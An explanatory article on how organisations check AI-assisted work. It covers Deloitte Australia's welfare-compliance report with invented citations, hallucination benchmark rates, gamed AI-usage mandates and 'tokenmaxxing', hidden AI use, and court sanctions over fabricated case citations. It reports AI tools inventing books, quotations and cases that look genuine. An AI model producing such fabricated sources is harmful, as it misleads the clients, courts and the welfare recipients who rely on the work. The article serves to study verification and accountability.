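# Checking AI-assisted work in organisations: pressures, oversight, verification and accountability

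## How an AI error passes through an organisation

Office workers in many fields now use AI systems to draft reports, write software, summarise documents and prepare decisions. The people and firms who issue the work stay responsible for it, so they need ways to find mistakes before they do harm. An AI error is a false, invented or unsuitable output or action of an AI system, whether or not anyone notices it. An escaped error is an AI error that passes every check and reaches a client, a court, a patient, a live system or the public.

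Several people can usually catch an AI error before it reaches the outside world: the person who used the tool, a colleague who reads the draft, whoever signs the work off for the organisation, and the client who receives it. In 2025, invented sources in a report that the consulting firm Deloitte Australia wrote for the Australian government got past all of these people before outsiders found them. Readers have found invented sources in other consulting firms' reports too, but this case is unusually well documented because two government departments released their correspondence with the firm.

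### The Deloitte Australia report

On 23 December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that automatically penalise welfare recipients, for example by pausing their payments. The department wanted independent assurance that the software followed the law and its own policy. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reported a price of A$440,000. It also reported that the Commonwealth ombudsman had found hundreds of payment suspensions unlawful, so a mistake about the law was serious.

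Deloitte used AI twice in the project. In a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September, Deloitte (2025) explained that it had first proposed using a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the software's code. The firm set out the risks and how it would limit them, and the client department assessed the proposal and agreed. The second use came at the end of the review, for what Deloitte called publishing tasks. The team gave AI tools a prepared summary of a court case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, and asked for a shorter one. It also gave them the source list and the draft citations to complete and format according to a style guide. One of the tools was MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house system, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, models far older than those of late 2026.

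The finished report cited two books that Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney, never wrote. It cited a 2012 journal article that does not exist, and it gave a real article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney a false title. It also quoted a "Justice Davis", citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of the orders in *Amato*. The judge's name was Davies, the orders have no such paragraphs, and nobody has traced the quoted words to the orders.

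Deloitte told the Department of Finance that everyone on the team had received training in using AI, including the need to check all outputs against source materials. By this account, staff reviewed the AI output before using it, correcting some errors and missing others. Six weeks later the firm's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised in a letter accepting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because the first describes a review that followed policy and the second a failure to follow the process. Neither letter identifies who read which pages or how long they had, so it is impossible to say whether the user, a colleague or the person who signed off had the best chance of stopping the errors.

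The client's own check is easier to reconstruct. In emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), an official gave Deloitte a timetable on 1 July: the department's comments by Wednesday, Deloitte's fixes on Thursday and delivery on Friday 4 July. The official also listed problems with the footnotes and references. About ten footnotes had broken links, and three page numbers were missing or misplaced. None of the listed problems concerned whether a source existed. It is unclear whether the draft the department had at the time already contained all the invented sources, but the companion Statement of Assurance, dated 18 June, cited one of the invented books.

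The department then put the report on its website. This happened in July according to press accounts, but on 14 August according to the department's secretary, quoted by the Canberra news site Region. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read the report. He told the Associated Press (2025) that the first error he noticed was one of the Crawford books, which he had never heard of and whose title was outside her field. He found up to 20 errors and alerted the press.

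### Correction and repayment

A reporter's questions reached the department and Deloitte on 22 August, seven weeks after delivery. That evening Deloitte assured the department in writing that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list, and attached replacements. Six footnotes that had cited one of the invented Crawford books now all cited the same real chapter, which Crawford had written with two colleagues. This repaired the reference list, but finding a source afterwards that fits a sentence does not show that the sentence was ever based on it. Rudge complained that Deloitte had cited his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy" without reading it.

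On 27 August, five days after the assurance, the reporter came back with the invented quotation from the body of the report and a case number that belonged to an unrelated migration case. The department's files contain a footnote-by-footnote check from the following weeks that repeatedly marks sources "unable to find". Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a new internal review, and the firm delivered corrected versions on 26 September, which the department published on 3 October. A further corrected report replaced them on 3 February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) web page.

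Deloitte and the department both held that the findings and recommendations stood. Rudge disagreed, telling Tadros and Karp that nobody could trust recommendations whose core analysis came from an AI system. His objection links the false citations to the code analysis, but Deloitte separated them in its letter, attributing the citations to the publishing tasks. If so, the citation errors are only weak evidence about the code analysis, though that doesn't show the analysis was sound.

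In a letter of 8 September, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, saying that this payment depended on a report of professional quality. The department added that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. According to the Greens press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), officials told a Senate hearing in October that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587, about 22 per cent of the fee.

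### What each safeguard would have done

In this case, oversight, verification and audit would have involved different people doing different things at different times, although people often use the words as if they meant one activity.

Human oversight is a deliberate arrangement in which people monitor an AI system and can correct or stop it. The code analysis had at least partial oversight, since the client knew about the tool, had weighed its risks and could have refused it. Oversight of the citations would have required a manager who knew the team was running the reference list through an AI tool and had the authority to hold the report back.

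Verification means checking a particular output against evidence of whether it is right, such as a source, a test or a recalculation. Here that meant searching a library catalogue for each book and opening the *Amato* orders to look for paragraph 25. The work is dull and requires no knowledge of AI. Oversight can happen without verification, as when a manager monitors a tool conscientiously but never opens a source.

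An audit is a systematic examination of a system, process or sample of outputs against stated criteria, by someone who did not produce them. If Deloitte's quality staff had routinely looked up 20 random footnotes from each finished report, they would have had about a two in three chance of checking at least one of the seven footnotes, out of 141 in this report, that cited the two invented Crawford books. The review under the chief risk officer was closer to an audit than anything done before delivery, but it came after the report had gone out with the errors. In June 2025, the UK's accountancy regulator criticised the Big Four accounting firms, including Deloitte, for failing to monitor how AI and automated tools affected the quality of their audits (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

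Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Deloitte had to explain itself to two departments, and senators then questioned the officials who had commissioned the work. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its client knew "the nature and cause of the errors". The client replied that nobody had ever told it that AI was the cause, and asked the firm to correct the statement. All of this came too late to keep an invented book out of the published report. Accountability prevents errors only if people expect it beforehand and check more carefully as a result.

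Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, and a firm can try to limit it in advance. In the original version of its *Statement of Assurance* (2025), Deloitte accepted no duty of care to anyone but the Australian government, so it accepted none to the welfare recipients whose payments the system controlled. The refund resulted from an exchange of letters about a contract, and no court ruled on what Deloitte owed.

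### Why AI errors are hard to spot

The false citations looked genuine because each invented book had a real professor as its author, a real legal publisher, a year and a page range. When a person is careless with references, the result tends to be a visible fault such as a missing date or a broken link, and the faults the department's official noticed in July were of that kind. The invented books had no links, so a broken link could not reveal them. Rudge noticed them because he knew the field well enough to find the title absurd, and few readers of a 237-page report could have done the same.

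AI models produce fluent inventions partly by guessing. A model asked to complete a citation has to fill a gap, and models differ greatly in how often they fill gaps with something false. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions on a broad range of topics. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives guessing rates of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

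bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news report, states that the firm calculates these percentages by dividing a model's wrong answers by all the questions it did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or refused to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly. Its 11 per cent rate applies to the remaining 42 per cent, so it gave wrong answers to roughly 5 per cent of all questions. A model with the same number of correct answers but a rate of 50 per cent would give wrong answers to 21 per cent of all questions.

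Higher accuracy does not make a model guess less. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test, 57 per cent, but a guessing rate of 86 per cent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. The April and autumn rates are not strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of the questions in October. The models in the April version had no access to search or other tools, so an office worker whose AI system can look things up may see a lower rate of invented answers.

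Errors on simpler questions are also hard to catch, because they are rare. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of the questions right on a single try, or one failure in every 25 to 50. The questions came in families of four close variants, and the study also measured the share of families in which a model succeeded consistently, across variants and repeated tries. By that measure the same five models averaged 85.8 per cent. Each of them could get a right answer in every family, but none did so every time. Someone who sees a tool succeed once at a task learns that it can do the task, but learns little about whether it will succeed on the next attempt.

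The researchers chose questions on which a failure would surprise people, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often AI fails in ordinary work. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* notes that leading models had improved significantly on these questions within six months.

AI errors also occur where experience with people would not predict them. Someone who can do advanced mathematics can also count mugs, so reviewers naturally check the easy parts less carefully. That inference doesn't hold for AI. Kelly and colleagues contrast its failure to count mugs with formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In their results, 73 per cent of all wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. In the Deloitte case, the client had considered the risks of using AI for the code analysis, which looked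 like the difficult part, but the errors that went undetected came from shortening a summary and tidying footnotes.

Errors are common in long professional tasks. Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026), a Polish news report, describes a November test from Google DeepMind and Artificial Analysis with 200 tasks that experts from 83 occupations helped to prepare. In one task, the AI system receives a building's floor plans, sections and elevations and has to find doors and windows that do not match. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 56.6 per cent, which is the weighted average share of the harder requirements that its work met. The score does not directly measure how many tasks it finished without a mistake. Even so, the AI system delivers its work as a finished report, spreadsheet or presentation. An experienced specialist would need three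 to eight hours to do one of these tasks, so a reviewer who tested every requirement could use up much of the time the AI system had saved.

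## Pressure to use AI, and pressure to hide it

Organisational pressure is anything in a job's rewards, penalties, workload or customs that makes one way of working safer or easier for the employee than another. It affects how much people use AI and how carefully they check its output.

The most direct pressure to use AI is a usage mandate, an employer's requirement or target for how much staff use it. An output target can create pressure without mentioning AI. If a manager expects twice as many reports from the same people, they may be unable to deliver them without AI, or to read closely what it produces. Short deadlines and staff cuts have much the same effect. In *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*, Jacobs summarises New York Times interviews with engineers whose teams had shrunk by half while the expected volume of code stayed the same. A website feature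 that used to take a few weeks now often had to be ready in a few days. AI was technically optional, but the engineers needed it to meet goals that affected their performance reviews.

Colleagues also put pressure on each other. An Amazon employee told the technology newsletter Big Technology that anyone who wrote documents without AI while teammates used it would end up in the company's performance-management system for failing to keep up. A product manager there said a written document had become "basically just a box to check".

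Executives want their firms to look modern. The Star's *Companies push employees to use AI* (2026) cites a survey by the consulting firm BCG in which 94 per cent of senior executives planned to keep investing in AI even if it did not pay off in 2026. The article describes a fear of missing out, though these plans could also reflect ordinary patience with a long-term investment. It also describes leaders who had moved from encouraging staff to threatening them. The chief executive of the freelance marketplace Fiverr told staff that AI was coming for their jobs.

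SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, surveyed 5,875 US workers in March and April 2026. Pressure to use AI was most common among entry-level and early-career staff, 45 per cent of whom reported it. Workers said the pressure came from senior leaders (38 per cent), themselves (37 per cent) and direct managers (36 per cent). Only 15 per cent reported that their workplace used negative consequences to promote AI, while 54 per cent said the pace of work had increased since AI tools arrived. Most of the pressure workers reported would therefore probably remain if employers stopped requiring them to use AI.

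### Rewarding what can be counted

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, published by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in 1991, sets out economists' standard account of how targets can unintentionally damage work. An employee divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure well and others badly or not at all. Rewarding a measured task draws more effort into it, as intended. If the tasks compete for the same time and attention, the reward also draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. The classic example is teaching, where a bonus for test scores can take time away from curiosity and clear thinking, which the tests do not capture.

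When staff work with AI, an employer can count their drafts, queries or lines of code, but careful checking leaves little trace. A reviewer who opened every source and found nothing wrong hands back the same document as a reviewer who opened none.

For the case where the employer can reward only the measured task, Holmström and Milgrom derived the best reward per unit of it:

reward = (B₁ − k × B₂) / (1 + r × σ² × c)

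Here B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of the measured task, B₂ is the value of one more unit of the unmeasured task, and k is how much of the unmeasured task the employee gives up for each extra unit of the measured one. The denominator makes the reward smaller the more employees dislike risk (r), the noisier the measure is (σ²) and the more the reward must rise to bring out extra effort (c).

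The top line matters most for checking. Suppose an extra hour of drafting is worth $100 to a firm, an extra hour of checking is worth $150, and each added hour of drafting displaces 0.8 hours of checking. The top line is then 100 − 0.8 × 150, or −20, so the firm loses by paying any bonus for drafting, even though drafting is valuable in itself. The model assumes that people do some of the unrewarded task anyway, out of habit, pride or a sense of duty, and the bonus reduces this voluntary checking.

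Organisations could reward checking as well, but they would need a way to measure it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "measurability gap", the difference between how well metrics capture what AI agents do and how well anyone can measure, reward and enforce verification. If a firm rewards people for the number of reviews they complete, they will complete more, but some of those reviews will consist only of clicking "approve".

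### A target of 200 queries a month

The best evidence on usage mandates comes from a large Chinese medical-device company. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) draws on the text and time of every query that the company's roughly 5,000 non-production employees sent to an internal AI assistant. The company opened the assistant to them on 1 March 2025. The assistant could search technical documents, customer records and regulatory files, and salespeople could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. By the end of the month, 14.8 per cent of employees had tried it.

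On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered everyone to send at least 200 queries a month. People who fell below 90 per cent of the target received a formal warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay, for repeated failures (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026, *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption*).

Many employees then did what the rule literally required. In months when they used the assistant at all, 12 per cent sent exactly 200 queries and 95 per cent sent no more than 220. The counts would not have clustered at one number if people had been asking questions as they came up in their work. Use also rose towards the deadline, from about 3 per cent of the month's queries on each working day in the first half of the month to 7–8 per cent on each of the last few days.

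The researchers classed 31 per cent of the queries as repeated or off-task. They counted a query as repeated only if it exactly duplicated one the same employee had sent earlier that month. An AI classifier judged whether queries were work-related, and it agreed well with human judges on a sample of 1,000. The 31 per cent could include some honest second attempts at a question, but it probably leaves out more queries than it wrongly includes, since an employee could avoid being counted by changing a word or by asking a work-related question whose answer nobody needed.

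Employees complained that 200 queries took too much time. In July, headquarters lowered the target to 100 without looking at what people had been asking. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and branches read the memo differently. Nineteen of the 42 branches in the study switched to the new target at once, eight switched between August and December, and 15 kept enforcing the old target to the end of the year.

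This confusion let the researchers compare employees under the two targets in the same month. Moving to the lower target cut the average employee's total by about 29 queries a month, or 30 per cent. The fall was much smaller than 100 partly because many employees sent no queries at all. About 26 of the 29 queries were repeated or off-task. The remaining fall of about three work-related queries was not statistically distinguishable from zero, though the margin of error allows for a fall of up to 12. Queries scored as most relevant to the employee's work rose by 11.5 a month.

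Under the lower target, 18 per cent of queries were repeated or off-task. The bunching moved to the new threshold, with 11 per cent of active users sending exactly 100 queries. But a quarter now exceeded the target by more than 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent before, so more people were using the assistant for reasons other than the rule.

Sales rose by 7 per cent among the sales staff, the only employees whose individual results the researchers could see. The estimate is based on more than 500 people in eight branches, with a margin of error from about 1 to 14 per cent, and it held up when the researchers left out any one branch. They could not tell whether sales rose because people spent less time filling the quota, asked better questions or avoided the end-of-month rush.

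The staggered rollout makes these results more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a change that affected the whole company, such as a busy season, would show up in both groups of branches. The comparison still depends on assuming that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Nobody assigned branches to the new target at random, and a branch that acts on a memo at once may have more flexible managers than one that waits for written confirmation. Before the switch, however, the groups had similar staff and AI use, and their trends did not diverge.

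The researchers cannot use the rollout to measure the effect of introducing a mandate, because every branch got the 200-query target on the same day. They also cannot identify the best target, because they observed only two.

The evidence on escaped errors is indirect. Gong and colleagues measured gaming and sales, but did not observe whether employees used or checked the assistant's answers. A pointless query wastes time, but an answer that nobody uses cannot put an invented source into a report. The sales result suggests that the wasted time came out of useful work, as the multitask model predicts, but whether that work included checking is unknown. A mandate could do more direct harm if employees comply in good faith and give the AI system real tasks that it does badly.

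### How Meta and Amazon changed course

Meta announced in November 2025 that it would consider employees' "AI-driven impact" in performance reviews from 2026. HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025) quotes the memo, in which the head of personnel wrote that the company wanted to recognise people "who are helping us get there faster". In January Meta also changed its review system to offer the highest performers bonuses of 200 per cent or more.

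An employee then built a leaderboard of the company's 250 heaviest AI users (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). It ranked them by tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models process and suppliers charge for, and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user's share could have cost the company over $1.4 million. Some people left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". The employee took the leaderboard down in April, two days after the press reported on it. Meta said it had not asked for this.

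In September 2026 Meta dropped "usage of AI" as a criterion from its guidance for performance reviews, according to WIRED. The new text refers to outcomes that "can be supported by AI or other means". Managers also told engineers that the company would not use token counts to judge their impact. A spokesman said that Meta had always evaluated people on their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in evaluations. This seems to conflict with WIRED's report that the old guidance referred to that label. About two dozen former employees make a related complaint in a lawsuit over the layoffs of May 2026. Some of them had been on health or family leave, when they could not build up any AI use, and say that the company penalised them for it. Meta denies the allegations.

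*Amazon's failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Amazon set a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week, and ranked them by token consumption. *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (Ars Technica, 2026) describes staff who automated unnecessary tasks to show managers that they were using AI. Amazon closed the leaderboard that month. In a statement reproduced in *Amazon Shuts Down AI Leaderboard After Employee 'Tokenmaxxing'* (2026), its spokesperson called it an informal tracker that a group of employees had created. The statement and the Human Resources Director article disagree about who ranked the developers, but this made little difference to whether staff inflated their usage, because people will inflate a number if they believe that their manager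 looks at it.

Amazon circulated new guidance to its software engineers in September and published it on 27 October. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, presents it as a revised description of the engineer's job in which the outcome matters most, whichever tools produced it. If current AI tools do not benefit an engineer's work, the guidance treats that as "a finding, not a failing". It also calls token consumption, adoption rates and counts of code changes and code reviews "deeply flawed" measures when separated from results, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop 'tokenmaxxing' to look productive*. Including code reviews is significant because counting them is the most obvious way to reward checking.

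Under the guidance, managers may still use the numbers "with care and judgment", and Amazon suggests looking at the teams that use AI least as well as those that use it most. An engineer on a low-use team might reasonably still feel watched. Amazon's preferred measure has its own multitask problem. One of its senior engineers told CNBC that the company looks at "feature velocity", which Business Today describes as including product launches and successful changes to live software. How much this protects checking depends on what counts as successful. If a change that fails a month later still counts, engineers gain by shipping quickly and reviewing lightly, and Amazon's outages make this a practical concern.

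Cost was a major reason the industry's mood changed. Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding by April and then capped each employee at $1,500 a month per tool, according to The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are 'tokenminimizing'*. A spending cap discourages pointless queries, but it doesn't give employees more time to check the output of useful ones. It could even discourage people from checking one AI system's work with a second.

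### The case for usage mandates

Mandates can still make sense. Learning a new tool takes time now and brings benefits later, if at all, so a busy employee can sensibly keep putting it off. Some employees also fear that showing what AI can do will put their jobs at risk. At the medical-device company, the share of employees who had ever used the assistant rose from 14.8 per cent at the end of March to 46 per cent a month later and 59 per cent by the end of June. Some of that growth might have happened without the mandate, because the company had allowed only a month for voluntary use, but gradual adoption is unlikely to explain a rise of 31 percentage points in the mandate's first month.

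First use does not show that anyone learned to use the assistant well, though, and two in five employees had still not sent a query by the end of June, despite the threat of fines. The workers in SHRM's survey rated rewards and repeated training well above penalties as ways to promote AI, but those are opinions about what worked, unsupported by any measure of skill.

Mandates may also make errors easier to trace. People who get no approved tool often use their own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*, cites an MIT study in which employees at more than 90 per cent of companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, while only 40 per cent of the companies had official subscriptions. A firm that moves this work onto its own system can keep records of it and trace an error back to the query that produced it. The firm doesn't need a target as high as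 200 to do this. With its lower target, the medical-device company kept nearly all the work-related use and lost most of the rest, which is a reason to start low, read a sample of the queries and adjust.

### Why people hide their use of AI

An employer's enthusiasm for AI does not stop employees from hiding their use of it. In *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report on their University of Melbourne team's survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, conducted from November 2024 to January 2025. They write that 61 per cent "avoided revealing when they had used AI" and 55 per cent "passed off AI-generated material as their own". Two thirds of those who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it.

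These figures count people who have ever done these things, not how often they do them. Someone who once kept quiet about a tidied-up email may count alongside someone who hides AI use every day, so the 61 per cent is not the share of documents in which AI use was hidden. The survey also predates the mandates of 2026, and habits may have changed since. The combination is still worrying, because if the 61 per cent and the two thirds both refer to the same AI users, at least 27 per cent had at some time both hidden their use of AI and relied on output they had not evaluated.

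Some people hide their use of AI because their employer has not approved it. In SHRM's survey, 8 per cent of workers used AI for work at organisations that had not introduced it. Others worry about what colleagues will think, and experiments suggest that this worry is justified. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), by Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll, reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. In one, people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary software tool at work. Those in the AI group expected others to see them as lazier and less competent, and were less willing to tell their manager. In another, participants read descriptions of employees and judged those who had help from AI more harshly than those who had other help or none.

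The penalty varied with the manager and the task. In a hiring experiment, managers who rarely used AI were less inclined to choose a candidate who used it, but managers who used it often were not. The penalty may therefore fade as more managers use AI. It also shrank when AI was plainly suited to the task.

*The transparency dilemma* (Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments comparing people and organisations that admitted using AI with others that did not, on tasks including grading, data analysis and design. Those who admitted it were trusted less in every experiment. The loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among participants who viewed technology favourably. Participants in both sets of experiments mostly judged strangers from short descriptions, so a colleague with ten years of good work might lose less trust.

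Some of the suspicion comes from experience. Lockey and Gillespie cite an American survey in which 40 per cent of workers had received "workslop" from a colleague in the past month, meaning AI-generated material that looks good but does little to advance the task. Each instance took the recipient almost two hours to sort out, and many recipients thought less of the sender. That reaction to bad work is fair, but the experiments are more troubling because the penalty fell on people whose work might have been good.

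An employee can thus be rewarded for using AI and penalised for being seen to use it. The sensible response for the employee is to log plenty of AI use on the firm's dashboard and not mention AI in the covering note. The firm then has a record of who used AI and when, but the colleague who reviews the document never sees that record.

### What a reviewer misses, and whether disclosure would help

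Reviewers never have time to check everything, so they look where mistakes seem likely. Few check whether a book cited by a colleague exists, because someone who cites a book has normally at least seen it mentioned somewhere. The official who commented on the Deloitte report's footnotes listed only the kinds of mistakes that human consultants make.

A reviewer who knew that an AI tool had completed the source list could look up every title before worrying about format. The reviewer could also ask the author different questions. If the AI system chose a source, asking the author why they chose it may produce only a plausible guess.

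Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. This counts against the hope that a declaration would no longer single anyone out if everyone had to make one. They also found that people lost still more trust when someone else exposed their use of AI. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as an honest declaration, an employee concerned only with keeping trust does better by hiding AI use whenever the chance of being found out is below one half. A disclosure rule therefore mainly penalises honest people unless there is some prospect of discovery. Deloitte had a disclosure rule and acknowledged breaking it.

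Employers could detect more undeclared AI use by comparing employees' declarations with company usage records. This would miss use through personal accounts, and might lead more people to use them. It would probably work better if employers also told staff that declaring AI use will not count against them in performance reviews, though employers cannot control what colleagues privately think.

The content of the declaration also matters, because once most documents involve some AI, a reviewer learns almost nothing from "AI was used". A reader of the Deloitte report would have known which pages to check if the declaration had read "An AI tool shortened the case summary and completed the citations; nobody has yet opened the sources". Lockey and Gillespie advise workers to explain how they used AI and what they checked when the stakes are high, partly to avoid seeming incompetent. Schilke and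 Reimann found that disclosure reduced trust under each wording they tried, so the advice may help the reviewer more than the author.

Neither set of experiments tested whether reviewers who know about AI use catch more errors. They plausibly would, but only if knowing leads them to make a specific check, such as looking up each title, rather than to distrust the author in general. For errors as serious and easy to detect as invented sources, an organisation can look up the sources in every document instead of relying on people to admit they used AI.

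## Professional duties and what happens when they are broken

Members of some professions must check their work whatever their employer wants, and whether or not anyone discloses the use of AI. A professional duty is an obligation attached to a profession that a court, regulator or professional body can enforce. It stays with the person whatever tool they use. An employer's rule is weaker because the employer writes it, can waive it when a deadline is tight, and decides what happens to anyone who breaks it. When Deloitte Australia broke its own policy on disclosing AI use, the client could ask for money back, but the consultants had no licence to lose. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a court filing answers to the judge, and perhaps later to the body that licenses lawyers, even if a senior partner approved skipping the check.

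Enforcing the duty to check, unlike enforcing a disclosure rule, does not require proof that anyone used AI. A lawyer who cites a case that does not exist has broken the duty, whatever the source of the citation.

### What lawyers have to check

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest US lawyers' association, applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. The opinion is only advice, but the states base their binding rules largely on the ABA's model. Under the duty of competence, lawyers must have the knowledge and take the care that a task needs, which for AI includes understanding roughly what the tool can do and reviewing its output. Under the duty of candour, they must not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, and must correct any they have already made. Under the duty of supervision, managers must make reasonable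 efforts to keep colleagues and assistants within the rules. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the opinion means that managing lawyers should set clear policies on AI, but how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task.

Courts have been less flexible about citations. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $15,000 each over more than two dozen false citations and misstatements. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* quotes the court's rule that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified". The rule applies equally to citations from research products made for lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found error rates of 17 to 33 per cent in such products, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. Newer versions may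 make fewer errors, but lawyers still have to read the cases they cite.

Some later rules restate the duty, and others ask for disclosure of AI use. UNC Law Library describes an amended state court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered requiring a certificate about AI and decided against it. The Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес reports in *Поліцейський з Англії попросив ШІ написати показання так, щоб суддя заплакав* (2026) that England's Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, recommended in October 2026 that witnesses of fact declare that AI had not generated or influenced their statements. The case for disclosure is weaker for lawyers' briefs than for witness statements, where the witness's own words are the evidence. Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal news site Above the Law,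 said in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that AI would soon be in so much office software that every document would need the label.

### A client who lost by default

In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a client lost its case because its lawyer would not check his citations. The toy company Flycatcher had sued a group of sellers, including Affable Avenue, for trademark infringement and related wrongs. On 20 June 2025 Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist, and several of the real ones did not contain the words he quoted.

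Judge Katherine Polk Failla's opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, dated 5 February 2026, reconstructs how Feldman worked. He told her under oath that he had not had time to go to a law library, where he could have used the standard databases. He found cases through web searches and vLex, a research tool with AI functions. He then ran some of his arguments through vLex again, put the brief through a citation checker called Paxton AI, and finally "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He admitted that he had never fully checked the citations himself.

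Failla accepted that AI had invented the cases, but she did not believe Feldman's suggestion that the automated checks had introduced the errors into a sound brief. Since the three reviews may not have happened as he described, they are poor evidence of how well one AI tool checks another. The reviews also did not relieve him of his duty to read the cases he cited, and by his own account he had cited cases without reading them.

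Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, found the errors within two days. He sent Feldman a list and gave him a chance to withdraw the brief. Feldman asked MacMull to check the corrected draft and falsely claimed that he had already told the court. MacMull informed the court on 26 June. When Failla demanded an explanation, Feldman sent her a letter about the scribes of ancient Assyria. It included a false quotation from *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made lawyers' use of ChatGPT notorious. In August, two weeks before the hearing on his conduct, he filed another brief with an invented case, although the correct citation was in the opposing brief he was answering.

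Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a lawyer who presents a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. Ending a case over a breach is an extreme step, so judges first consider whether the lawyer acted in bad faith, how far the misconduct harmed the other side, whether it formed a pattern, whether the lawyer corrected it and whether it is likely to happen again. Judge Failla found against Feldman on every point. She found that he had either known his method was likely to produce false citations or deliberately avoided finding out, and the law treats both as bad faith. She struck out Affable's papers and entered a default judgment against it, leaving the damages for later.

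Nothing in the judge's opinion suggests that Affable knew what its lawyer was doing, but US law generally binds clients to their lawyers' acts. Much of the penalty therefore fell on Affable, although the duty was personal to Feldman and Affable could not have performed it. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the judge awarded nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed the citations. Its description suggests that it concerns the same case, so Feldman apparently had to pay too.

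### Why some lawyers get off lightly

Less than two months after *Flycatcher*, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, reprimanded a lawyer for citing invented cases but imposed no other penalty. The lawyer, a former chief immigration judge, had cited two non-existent cases and a false quotation in *Dec v. Mullin*, an immigration appeal decided on 30 March 2026. They appeared in the brief's section on the standard of review, a largely routine passage on how closely the appeals court should examine the decision below.

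The lawyer denied at the hearing that she had used AI. She later wrote to the court that she had pasted the cases from another brief that she could no longer find, and apologised for not verifying them (National Law Review, *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear*, 2026). *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief* (Bott, 2026) reports that the judges thought her denial plausible. The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, limits the mild result to "these specific circumstances".

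If her account is right, an AI error can spread through ordinary copying to lawyers who have never used a chatbot. A rule aimed only at AI users would not cover these lawyers, but any of them would have stopped the error by reading the cases.

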